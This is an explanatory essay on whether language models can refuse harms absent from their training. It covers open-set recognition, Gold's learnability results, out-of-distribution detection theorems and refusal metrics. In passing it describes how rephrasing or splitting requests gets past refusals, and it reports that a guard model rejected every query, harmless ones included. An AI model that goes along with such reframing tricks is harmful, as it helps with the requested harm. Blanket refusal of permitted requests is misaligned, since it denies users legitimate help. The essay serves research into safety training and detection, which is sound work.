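# Can a Language Model Refuse Harms It Has Never Seen? Negative Examples, Open-Set Recognition and Training-Data Filtering

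## What does it mean to reject something never seen before?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and nearly every chatbot is built on one. Developers want such a model to decline some requests, such as one for help with a bank robbery. Researchers use "refusal" to mean declining a request because it is harmful, so a model that fails to answer because it lacks the knowledge has not refused.

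Developers teach language models to refuse mostly by example. No set of examples can cover every harmful request, so a model's safety depends partly on how it handles requests unlike any of those examples. Computer vision researchers faced the same problem years before chatbots became common. They called it open-set recognition, which means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training.

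### How a model learns what to refuse

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, a large model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting "base model" contains a broad range of information, including some about poisons, frauds and weapons, because the internet contains text about them. Developers can remove some of that text before pretraining, which is called data filtering.

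Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and the part called safety training teaches it which requests to refuse and which to answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one method. Crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task they picked the better reply, and on the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team used these choices to train a preference model, a second network that scores replies roughly as the workers would. Training the assistant with these scores as rewards made high-scoring replies more likely. A request labelled as one to refuse is a negative example, meaning an example from outside the class of requests the model should help with.

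Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, reports the same order of pretraining and post-training. It also describes safeguards around the finished model that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. One common safeguard is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers.

Pretraining and safety training use different data, so a harm can be missing from the safety examples and still appear on many pages of the pretraining corpus.

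### Closed-set and open-set classification

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs. For each new picture, the program computes a score for "cat" and a score for "dog" and returns the label with the higher score. If someone gives it a picture of a lorry, it still returns "cat" or "dog" because those are its only possible outputs.

Closed-set classification assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes known in training. Bendale and Boult (2016) observed that image networks designed this way must choose a known class, and often do so with high confidence on images that people find meaningless. Open-set classification drops this assumption, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs must still tell them apart but must also be able to return "neither".

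Rejecting every picture on which the classifier is unsure would still let some unknown objects through, because, as *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al.) puts it, "uncertain is not unknown". The scores compare cat with dog, so the classifier can confidently label a lorry a dog if the lorry happens to share far more features with the dogs in the training set than with the cats.

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem geometrically. A classifier that represents each picture as a point and separates the classes with a flat boundary labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from the dogs in the training set. A raccoon that falls on that side is therefore labelled "dog" too, even if the training set contained no raccoons. The paper adds a penalty for open space risk, the fraction of the "dog" region that lies far from the known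 examples. Training then has to balance fitting the known pictures against keeping that region small.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the classifier has to identify. If cats and dogs are the only training, target and test classes, the formula gives 1 − √(4/4), or 0%. Adding lorries to the test raises openness to about 11%. With 100 test classes, it is about 80%. A public chatbot is near the top of this scale, since its users may ask for anything.

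Another repair is to add an "other" class and fill it with negative examples, such as birds and bicycles. Koch and colleagues (2023), in *LORD: Leveraging Open-Set Recognition with Unknown Data*, distinguish these "known unknown" classes, which appear in training without being targets, from "unknown unknown" classes, which appear only in testing. As Scheirer and colleagues put it, borrowing from earlier work, "each negative example is negative in its own way", so training on bicycles may help the classifier reject lorries but doesn't guarantee it.

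Larger training sets have not eliminated the problem. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models trained on internet-scale collections of images and text and found them still vulnerable to open-set conditions. For text, *Beyond the Known* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-set methods still train models as if every input had a known label, and that this makes the models overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

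### Two defaults for a novel request

Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, a chatbot always has refusal as a possible output. Its designers still have to choose between two basic designs for handling requests that resemble nothing in training.

A system can accept everything except recognised harms, or reject everything except recognised acceptable uses. Suppose each kind of system receives two requests that are new to it: a swindler wants a telephone script for a cloned voice that will coax a bank code out of a pensioner, and a beekeeper wants to know how to destroy a diseased colony. The first system answers both, so it helps the swindler, an error called a miss. The second refuses both, so it turns away the beekeeper's harmless request, an error called over-refusal. Both systems handle the new requests by default, without judging them on their merits.

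In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) defend rejection by default. They argue that defenders have to keep extending a catalogue of known harms, because attackers need only find a form of request it lacks. Their system learns what acceptable prompts look like, without any harmful examples, and flags whatever deviates. This treats safety as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that do not come from the distribution on which a model was trained or calibrated. The drawback is that their definition of the inputs to flag groups off-topic queries with toxic and adversarial ones, so a system built on it has no separate category for odd but innocent questions.

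Ordinary safety training leans towards accepting requests, since most of post-training rewards helpful answers. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did "much worse than chance" at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. One would expect this if the most helpful reply to a would-be bank robber is also the most harmful. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data largely resolved the conflict, but the mixture had to include harmful conversations.

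Developers also have reason to avoid blocking too much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Dual-use work in virology and toxicology remained blocked.

### Four senses of "unseen"

A harmful request can be new to a model in four ways, and experiments on "unseen" harms often test only one. A request for help forging a medical prescription can illustrate all four.

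Sometimes only the wording is new. The model saw the request in safety training, but now the user presents it as a scene in a play or splits it into steps that look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it up. Anthropic's reviewers saw a mild case in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. It was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as a violent extremist when the user presented the task as an academic or historical exercise.

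A request can be new because it is in a language that the safety examples did not include. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used safety data in 44 languages and tested in 60, so 16 of the tested languages never appeared in the safety data. After training, harmful requests succeeded almost as rarely in those 16 as in the others, with a gap of at most 1.2 percentage points. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) used safety data only in languages with abundant text, and its results varied more by model and test. After training, Gemma-2-9B-it complied with 1.16% of the harmful requests in one multilingual test, and Qwen3-8B with 5.88%. On a second test, Qwen3-8B complied with 23.39%.

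Something never seen before can be a category of harm absent from safety training. For example, the safety examples might cover weapons and fraud but not prescriptions. The model has still read about prescriptions, forgery and drug abuse in pretraining, and might infer from this that helping someone forge a prescription is harmful. Such gaps are hard to avoid. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, the harmful conversations covered only what the crowdworkers thought of trying.

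A subject can be absent from pretraining, meaning that the model has read little or nothing about it. Developers can cause this deliberately by filtering the data, and it also happens when a subject first appears after the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.1, so the model would have learned nothing about a drug first sold that August. Asked about misusing the drug, it might refuse, admit ignorance or make something up. Only the first counts as refusal, though the other two may also leave the user without usable help.

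Evidence about one of these senses does not settle the others. A model that refuses in a held-out language may have seen the same harm many times in English, so its success is weak evidence that it would refuse a missing category of harm. Success on a missing category may depend on knowledge from pretraining, in which case it is weak evidence about subjects absent from the pretraining corpus. Failures don't generalise either, since a model that misses a harmful request written as a play script may still recognise the same request when it is stated plainly.

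Even the people who run a test can be unsure in what sense its prompts are new to the model. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of prompts that mix languages, notes that a language's scarcity in pretraining could make a model worse at recognizing harmful content, while its scarcity in safety training could make the model less likely to refuse content it does recognize as harmful. The experiment did not measure how much of each language was in either set of training data, so it could not tell the two causes apart.

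### How researchers score refusal

Four measures are common in this field, and we can define them using ten invented requests. A detector scores each request between 0 and 1, with higher scores for requests it rates as more likely to be harmful.

| Request | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email that poses as a bank to steal passwords | harmful | 0.97 |
| Help me break into my neighbour's house | harmful | 0.91 |
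| Forge a prescription for me | harmful | 0.84 |
| Write messages to frighten my former partner | harmful | 0.76 |
| How do I kill a frozen program on my computer? | safe | 0.62 |
| Which cleaning products should I never mix? | safe | 0.41 |
| Write a cloned-voice script to get a pensioner's bank code | harmful | 0.35 |
| How did the plague spread in the fourteenth century? | safe | 0.22 |
| Suggest a soup for six people | safe | 0.10 |
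| Translate a birthday greeting | safe | 0.04 |

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful input above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Five harmful and five safe requests make 25 pairs. Four of the harmful requests score higher than all five safe ones, which accounts for 20 pairs. The cloned-voice script scores higher than three of the five safe requests, which adds 3 more. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92.

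FPR@95 is the share of safe inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. Catching four of the five harmful inputs would be only 80%, so the detector has to catch all five, which means lowering the threshold to 0.35. At that threshold it also flags two of the five safe inputs, the ones about the frozen program and the cleaning products. FPR@95 is therefore 40%, which is poor even though the detector's AUROC looked good.

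The other two measures describe what a system does at the threshold it uses. Suppose it refuses every request scoring above 0.5 and answers the rest. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests it answers, here one in five, or 20%. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe requests it refuses, also one in five. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.3, the attack success rate falls to zero and the over-refusal rate doubles to 40%.

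A model can easily perfect either of these last two figures at the expense of the other. In the tests of *Safe responses matter* (2026), a guard model called QGuard rejected every query, harmful or safe. AUROC is harder to inflate, but it can hide differences that matter in use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares detectors that read a model's internal activations, all with an AUROC above 0.96. Two of them differed in AUROC by only 0.007, but when false alarms were limited to 1% of safe requests, one caught about 80% of the harmful requests and the other about 71%.

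Anthropic publishes both kinds of figure for Fable 5.1, from tests in seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests gave no help with the harm, and it refused none of the harmless requests. The instructions that accompany each conversation on the company's chat site raised the first figure substantially, to 99.53%, and refusals of harmless requests slightly, to 0.34%.

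Such numbers also depend on how replies are graded. Some of the replies that Anthropic marked as harmful declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one, the model refused to name an injection dose but described how to make the injection safer. A grader who looked only for refusal wording might have judged that reply harmless.

In the toy table, the detector missed the one harm that resembled nothing it had seen. It might have caught that harm with more examples of fraud, and a system trained only on ordinary requests might have caught it too. Developers considering whether to remove harmful text from a model's training data need to know whether a model must learn about a harm to refuse it. They also need to know which of these approaches works, and for which sense of "unseen".

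## Can the boundary be learned from acceptable examples alone?

A developer who would rather not collect harmful requests could train a system only on acceptable ones and hope that it learns the boundary between the two. E. Mark Gold studied a general form of this problem in 1967, when he asked whether a learner that sees only correct sentences of a language can work out which language it is. For most collections of possible languages, it cannot.

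### Gold's game

In this theory a language is any set of strings, so the set of all acceptable requests counts as one. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) restates Gold's model as a game. The learner, which can be any algorithm, knows a list of candidate languages. An adversary, an opponent who makes the task as hard as the rules allow, secretly picks one candidate as the target and shows its members one at a time. The adversary may show members in any order and repeat them, but must eventually show every one. After each one, the learner guesses which candidate is the target, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right.

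The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. A list of candidates is identifiable if one learner can do this for every candidate on it, whatever order the adversary presents the examples in.

In the standard example, the candidates are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards. If the numbers stand for requests and the target set contains the acceptable ones, the learner has to find out whether the acceptable requests stop and, if so, where.

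One strategy is to guess the smallest candidate that contains everything seen so far. This works whenever the target is finite, because its largest number eventually appears. If the target is the set of all whole numbers, though, the learner keeps enlarging its guess and is never right. Always guessing "all whole numbers" succeeds only in that case.

No cleverer strategy can succeed everywhere. Suppose someone claims to have a learner that identifies every candidate. The adversary can defeat it as follows:

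1. Show the number 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}. The learner must do this eventually, because an endless run of 1s is a legitimate presentation of {1}.
2. Show the number 2 again and again until the learner guesses {1, 2}. It must do this too, because the sequence is now a legitimate presentation of {1, 2}.
3. Carry on with 3, then 4, and so on.

If the learner never guesses the correct finite set at some stage, the adversary repeats the same number forever, and the learner fails to identify that set. If the learner passes every stage, the adversary has shown every whole number, so the target is the set of all whole numbers. But the learner has guessed finite sets infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer.

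If the learner's guess is too large, no example will reveal the error, because the guess already contains everything the learner will ever see. The learner can only find out that a guess is too small, which happens when the adversary shows a member outside it.

Negative examples remove this difficulty. Suppose the adversary must now show every whole number, labelled "in" or "out". The learner guesses "all whole numbers" until it sees a number labelled "out", then guesses the set from 1 to the largest number labelled "in" so far. If the target is {1, 2, 3}, both 3 and some larger number eventually appear, and every later guess is correct. If the target is the set of all whole numbers, no "out" label ever appears, so the learner keeps its first guess, which is correct.

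The same idea works for any list of candidates that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The learner guesses the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target misclassifies at least one string, so the learner eventually rules it out when it sees that string's label.

In one respect, the number example makes negative examples look too useful. A learner that sees 50 labelled "out" can conclude that 51 is out as well, because every candidate set is an unbroken run of numbers from 1. Harmful requests have no such order, so a label on a request about burglary may be little help in classifying one about a forged prescription.

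### When positive examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of candidate sets let a learner identify the correct set from positive examples. Each candidate L must have a "tell-tale", a finite set T of its members such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the correct set is a smaller candidate inside L. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) gives this condition as necessary and sufficient for every countable list, meaning one whose candidates can be numbered, when the learner's computing power is unlimited.

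In the number example, {1, 2, 3} has the tell-tale {3}, because every candidate that contains 3 also contains 1 and 2. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member, say 70, and so fits inside the smaller candidate {1, 2, …, 70}.

Small changes to the list of candidates can restore identifiability. If we remove the set of all whole numbers, guessing the smallest consistent candidate always works. If we keep the infinite set but stop the finite candidates at {1, 2, …, 100}, then {101} is a tell-tale for the infinite set, and a learner that sees 101 can conclude that all whole numbers are acceptable. What a learner can infer from acceptable examples therefore depends on which boundaries it considers possible before it sees any examples.

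### Producing acceptable text without knowing the boundary

A learner that cannot identify the target may still be able to produce new members of it. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the goal of Gold's game. Their learner must output strings it has not yet seen, and from some point on, all of them must belong to the target. They proved that a learner can do this from positive examples alone for every countable list of infinite languages.

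A variant of the number example shows why this is easier. Every candidate contains all the even numbers. The first also contains 1, the second contains 1 and 3, the third contains 1, 3 and 5, and so on, and one further candidate contains all whole numbers. Gold's argument still applies, so no learner can identify every candidate, but a learner that outputs only new even numbers never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method is also cautious. It moves towards smaller and smaller candidates that fit the evidence, until it draws its outputs from the target or a subset of it.

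The drawback is that the learner may never produce much of what is allowed. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas point out that the definition lets an algorithm leave out some of the target's strings. The even-number strategy, for example, leaves out every odd number, including the acceptable ones.

It also depends on the learner choosing what to output, and a chatbot doesn't choose its users' requests. If a user asks about an odd number, the chatbot has to decide whether that number belongs to the set, which the cautious strategy avoids doing.

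### Detecting a model's errors is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues studied a problem closer to screening. Let K be the set of all true statements and G the set of statements a language model can output. A detector receives members of K one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether G contains any statements outside K, which are the model's "hallucinations". The argument applies to sets in general, so K could also be the set of acceptable replies.

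They proved that a detector trained only on members of K exists exactly when the list of candidates for K is identifiable. One direction is simple, because a learner that has identified K can search all possible statements in order for one that is in G but not in K.

For the other direction, suppose we have a working detector and want to identify K. We give the detector each candidate on the list as if it were a model's output. If the candidate contains anything outside K, the detector eventually reports false outputs. If it lacks some member of K, that member eventually appears among the examples and rules it out. In the limit, the first candidate on the list to pass both checks is K. A detector would therefore solve Gold's problem, so it cannot exist for any list on which Gold's problem has no solution.

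With negative examples, detection becomes possible for every countable list. The detector receives every possible statement, labelled true or false. It reports that the model does not hallucinate until it receives a statement that is labelled false and is in G, and from then on it reports that the model does. If the model can output a false statement, its label arrives after some finite time.

Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, and it shows that labelled examples from outside the target provide information that no number of examples from inside it can. But their detector never generalises. It misses each false statement until that statement is labelled, like a blocklist that eventually contains them all. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some examples of harm help a system recognise other harms, which is what a developer with a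 limited set of negative examples needs to know. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector would need, and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

### Avoiding a harmful part of the language

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) applies the theory directly to harm. Its game has two hidden languages, a target K and a harmful language H, which may overlap. An adversary shows the learner strings from both, labels each string with the language it comes from, and eventually shows every member of each language. The learner must output new strings that belong to K but not to H. If there are only finitely many such strings, or none, it must instead output a special symbol meaning that it has nothing safe to produce. This symbol resembles a refusal, but it rejects the whole task rather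 than a particular question, because the game has no user requests.

Their first theorem shows that a learner cannot always identify the safe part of K, even when it sees examples of harm. In their construction, K contains all the integers. The harmful set H contains zero, the positive even numbers, and either all the negative numbers or only those down to some unknown limit. The adversary waits until the learner guesses that no negative number is harmful, and then reveals that −1 is. When the learner guesses that the harm stops at −1, the adversary reveals −2, and so on. This is Gold's argument with a growing harmful set instead of a growing acceptable set.

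Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure to the learner not seeing every possible negative example, but in their construction every integer outside the safe set eventually appears with a harmful label. The learner instead lacks a reliable example of safety, because a string labelled as a member of K may later appear as a member of H. In the game of Karbasi and colleagues, a "true" label was final. Ordinary safety training is closer to that game in this respect, since a request that annotators say the model should answer is meant to be acceptable overall, although the labels cover only a tiny fraction of possible requests.

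Their second theorem is that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, so a method that worked for every pair of lists would also solve Gold's problem for every list. Their proof uses the supposed safe generator to work out which candidates contain which others, then picks the smallest that fits the evidence. This step has a gap, because in the example with even and odd numbers it is easy to see which candidates contain which, and identification is still impossible.

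The result on hallucinations can be used to repair the theorem. If the safe generator is given a candidate language as its target and the members of the true language as its harmful examples, it should settle on the "nothing safe" symbol exactly when the candidate has no members outside the true language. Replacing each string with infinitely many numbered copies handles the case where the candidate has only finitely many such members. The generator therefore solves hallucination detection, which is as hard as identification.

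Anastasopoulos and colleagues also found that safe generation is possible if, for every pairing of a possible target with a possible harmful language from the lists, infinitely many strings belong to the target but not to the harmful language. The learner can then take the smallest plausible target, remove the largest plausible harmful language, and output strings from what is left. Without this guarantee, there may be nothing left, even when the real target contains plenty of safe strings. They conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable, while narrow definitions can be workable. A rule against every string containing the word "bomb", for example, is easy to follow, but it is a poor definition of harm because it blocks history lessons and allows text that helps with most crimes.

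### Learning from a finite sample

Gold's game has no probabilities and allows unlimited time. Statisticians use a less strict standard. They ask whether a detector trained on a finite sample can get close to the lowest possible error rate, and closer as the sample grows.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked this question about out-of-distribution detection. The detector trains only on data from the familiar distribution and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, in unknown proportions. It must do well whatever the unfamiliar distribution is. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every pair of distributions, unless the detector is so limited that it can divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar in only one way.

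One reason the boundary can't be learned from acceptable examples alone is that acceptable and harmful requests overlap. A careful parent and a poisoner might both ask which cleaning products they should never mix. The best policy for that question depends on what share of the people asking are poisoners, and a training set of innocent requests contains no information about that.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable even if no input comes from both distributions. This second result covers detectors that can accept infinitely many inputs but have finite VC dimension, a limit on flexibility that normally guarantees learning is possible in ordinary classification. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so they don't merely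 reflect a badly chosen threshold.

For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, they found that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 pieces. Even then, a detector that only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs must be able to represent almost every possible way of dividing them.

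A detector can learn the boundary from familiar examples alone if there is a large enough gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) first strengthens the earlier negative result, proving that a lack of overlap is not enough even for a detector with unlimited flexibility and no limit on its number of samples. The paper then assumes that every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance from every familiar one. Under this assumption, the detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy has a fixed upper limit.

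This proves that learning from acceptable examples alone can work, provided we know the size of the gap and measure distance in a way that puts harmful requests far from harmless ones. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is closer in spelling to "How do I kill a frozen pigeon?" than to "My laptop has stopped responding", so a detector for harmful requests needs a measure based on meaning. Even then, some harmful requests may be close to harmless ones.

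### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Another common proposal is to model how likely each input is and reject the unlikely ones. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that such a detector can make mistakes even if it estimates the probabilities perfectly.

Their argument concerns probability density, which is the amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume. Density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the data. If an invertible function f replaces each value x with a new value f(x), then in one dimension the density changes like this:

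new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ |f′(x)|

Here f′(x) is the slope of f, which measures how much the change of scale stretches the line around x. Stretching spreads the same probability over a greater length, which lowers the density, and squeezing raises it. In more than one dimension, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope.

Suppose a system describes each request by a number between 0 and 1, with 90% of requests spread evenly over the lower half and 10% spread evenly over the upper half. The densities are 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so a density detector treats the upper half as suspicious. If we stretch the lower half by a factor of 9 and squeeze the upper half to a tenth of its length, the densities become 1.8 ÷ 9 = 0.2 and 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2. The detector now treats the lower half as suspicious, although the requests are the same and we can recover every original number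 from the new one.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of coordinates can give every point any chosen density, including the same density everywhere. In two or more dimensions, it can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They conclude that a density-based detector always relies on an assumption about which coordinates are right, and that its designers seldom state this assumption.

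They suggest that the detector instead divide the density of ordinary data by that of a "background" distribution. A change of coordinates alters both densities by the same factor, so it leaves the ratio unchanged. But the designer has to specify the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Real negative examples can inform that guess. Outlier exposure uses them directly by training a detector on some examples of what it should reject.

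The formula doesn't apply directly to text, because text consists of separate symbols, not continuous values. Le Lan and Dinh note that text has a similar problem, since arbitrary choices such as how to split words into pieces also change the probabilities. Some detectors for language models use internal activations, which are lists of continuous numbers, and the argument does apply to a density fitted to those activations.

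### What the theorems imply for real models

These impossibility results show that no single method succeeds in every case the theorem allows, but a method could still succeed in the cases people care about. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than the theory predicts because real data have helpful properties and real samples are typical rather than the worst an adversary could choose.

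Karbasi and colleagues argue that their negative result should carry over to real systems, since their setting already favours the learner with clean data, unlimited computing power and a clear line between true and false. That is a fair reply to the hope that faster computers will solve the problem, but it is less convincing about prior knowledge. The theorem requires the learner to succeed on every candidate in the list, whereas a real model may start with such knowledge and be justified in ignoring most of them.

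Prior knowledge can also mislead a learner. The finite candidates on the shortened list from earlier stop at {1, 2, …, 100}. If the true boundary is 150, a learner using that list will conclude that every number is acceptable when it sees 101. A chatbot would make the equivalent mistake if it treated permission to discuss one sensitive subject as permission to discuss them all.

The positive results need as much caution as the negative ones, because a guarantee "in the limit" puts no bound on how long learning takes. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) shows that a learner can be certain to succeed eventually with no bound on its errors over any fixed period. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, found that even for simple families of languages, the number of examples needed can exceed any bound a computer could calculate. So even if negative examples guarantee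 a perfect detector in the limit, the first hundred thousand labels may improve it very little.

A language model differs most from these learners in what it has read before safety training begins. Karbasi and colleagues treat pretraining as a supply of positive examples, which is reasonable if the task is to learn what text looks like. For learning what to refuse, however, the corpus contains both positive and negative examples. It includes court reports, safety warnings and arguments about right and wrong, and many of these describe an act and condemn it on the same page. They can serve as negative examples even though nobody labelled them as such.

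A model that later trains only on acceptable requests therefore has an advantage over Gold's learner when its pretraining corpus includes a harm that its safety examples omit. What it learned in pretraining may already help it reject a boundary that is too wide. If the corpus omits the harm too, the model has to rely on what it has learned about other harms, and none of these theorems guarantees that this will be enough.

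## How well do classifiers reject classes they were never shown?

The theorems describe the worst case, so we need experiments to find out how often detectors fail on ordinary data. Researchers usually train a classifier on some of the classes in a labelled collection, then test it on a mixture of those classes and the ones they withheld. Most of these experiments used images, and the networks tested up to 2021 are small by current standards. But the experimenters generally knew which classes a network had seen, which is hard to establish for a chatbot trained on much of the internet.

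### Penalising a classifier for claiming too much

Scheirer and colleagues defined their penalty, open space risk, with this formula:

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx ÷ ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier labels the point x "dog" and 0 otherwise. O is open space, the region far from the known examples, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the dogs in the training set. Each integral measures how much of its region the classifier labels "dog". Suppose one number describes each picture and all the known dogs lie between 0 and 10. A classifier that accepts 0 to 100 has an open space risk of 90/100, or 0.9, while one that accepts only 0 to 12 has a risk of 2/12, or about 0.17.

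A flat boundary does very badly on this measure. If the training data fill a ball of radius r inside a larger ball of radius R, the risk is roughly 1 − (r/R)^d, where d is the number of measurements per picture. When R is twice r, the risk is about 99.9% with only ten measurements. One of the paper's image descriptions used 3,780 measurements.

Their remedy, the "1-vs-set machine", adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that the classifier accepts only examples in the slab between them. Training moves the two boundaries to minimise open space risk plus a weighted measure of training error. The slab has a finite width but extends without limit in every other direction.

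In the main experiment, each classifier learned one target class from 70 pictures, with 14 pictures from each of five other classes as negative examples. It was then tested on 87 negative classes. Accuracy is a poor score for such a test, because a classifier that finds only one of 100 dogs and rejects all 100,000 other pictures is still 99.9% accurate. The paper instead used the F-measure, which combines the share of dogs found with the share of "dog" labels that are right. That classifier's F-measure is about 0.02 out of 1. The new machines beat standard classifiers with flat boundaries in all but one comparison. Every classifier tested scored lower as the number of negative classes in training dropped from 30 to 3, so training on known negatives helped with unknown ones.

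### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult adapted the idea to neural networks. Such a network ends by computing one score per class, called an activation, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class j = e^(score of j) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The known classes share all the probability, so none is left for "something else". Their replacement, OpenMax, works as follows:

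1. For each class, average the activations of the training images that the network classified correctly. The average for hammerhead sharks includes high scores for other sharks and whales, and low ones for baseballs.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, take the ten highest-scoring classes and use the curves to estimate how likely the image is to be an outlier for each.
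4. Remove a matching share of each class's score, with smaller deductions for lower-ranked classes, and give the total to a new class called "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a picture of a lorry scores 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If the lorry's pattern of scores is so unlike the average dog's that OpenMax moves 80% of the dog score to "unknown", that leaves 1 for "dog" and 4 for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 84%, and OpenMax rejects the picture.

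Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax, their method for rejecting unknown classes, on an image network trained on 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 80,000 test images included 15,000 from 360 classes absent from the network's training and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network, about 12% of the total. But rejecting images whose softmax probability fell below a threshold achieved most of that gain. OpenMax handled only 3,450 more images correctly than the best such threshold.

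The paper acknowledges that OpenMax will probably not reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. An unfamiliar species of shark, for example, produces much the same pattern as a familiar one. The method also doesn't avoid negative examples entirely, because the paper recommends using a sample of unknown images to choose its settings.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods

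Generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, seem a natural alternative because many can estimate how likely any input is. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with two sets of small colour pictures. CIFAR-10 contains ten classes of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

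"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports a test of Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. The test measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per picture in favor of the house numbers. A detector that rejected unlikely images would therefore have rejected the animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

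Two other kinds of generative model made the same mistake. So did a model trained on pictures of clothing when tested on handwritten digits, but a model trained on house numbers did not when tested on CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the location and variance of the data. A bell curve shows roughly how this can happen. Its density is highest at the centre, so new values that all lie near the centre have a higher average density than the widely spread values the curve was fitted to.

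Le Lan and Dinh later proved that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection. These experiments show that detection can also fail when a model is trained on one ordinary collection of photographs and tested on another, without anyone choosing the data's coordinates to cause the failure.

### Outlier exposure

To train a detector on examples of what to reject, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

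loss = average over familiar examples of L(f(x), y) + λ × average over outliers of L_OE

The first term is the usual penalty for misclassifying a familiar example x with label y. For an ordinary classifier, the second term is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities for an outlier x′ and an even split among the k known classes:

L_OE = −(1/k) × sum over classes of log f_c(x′)

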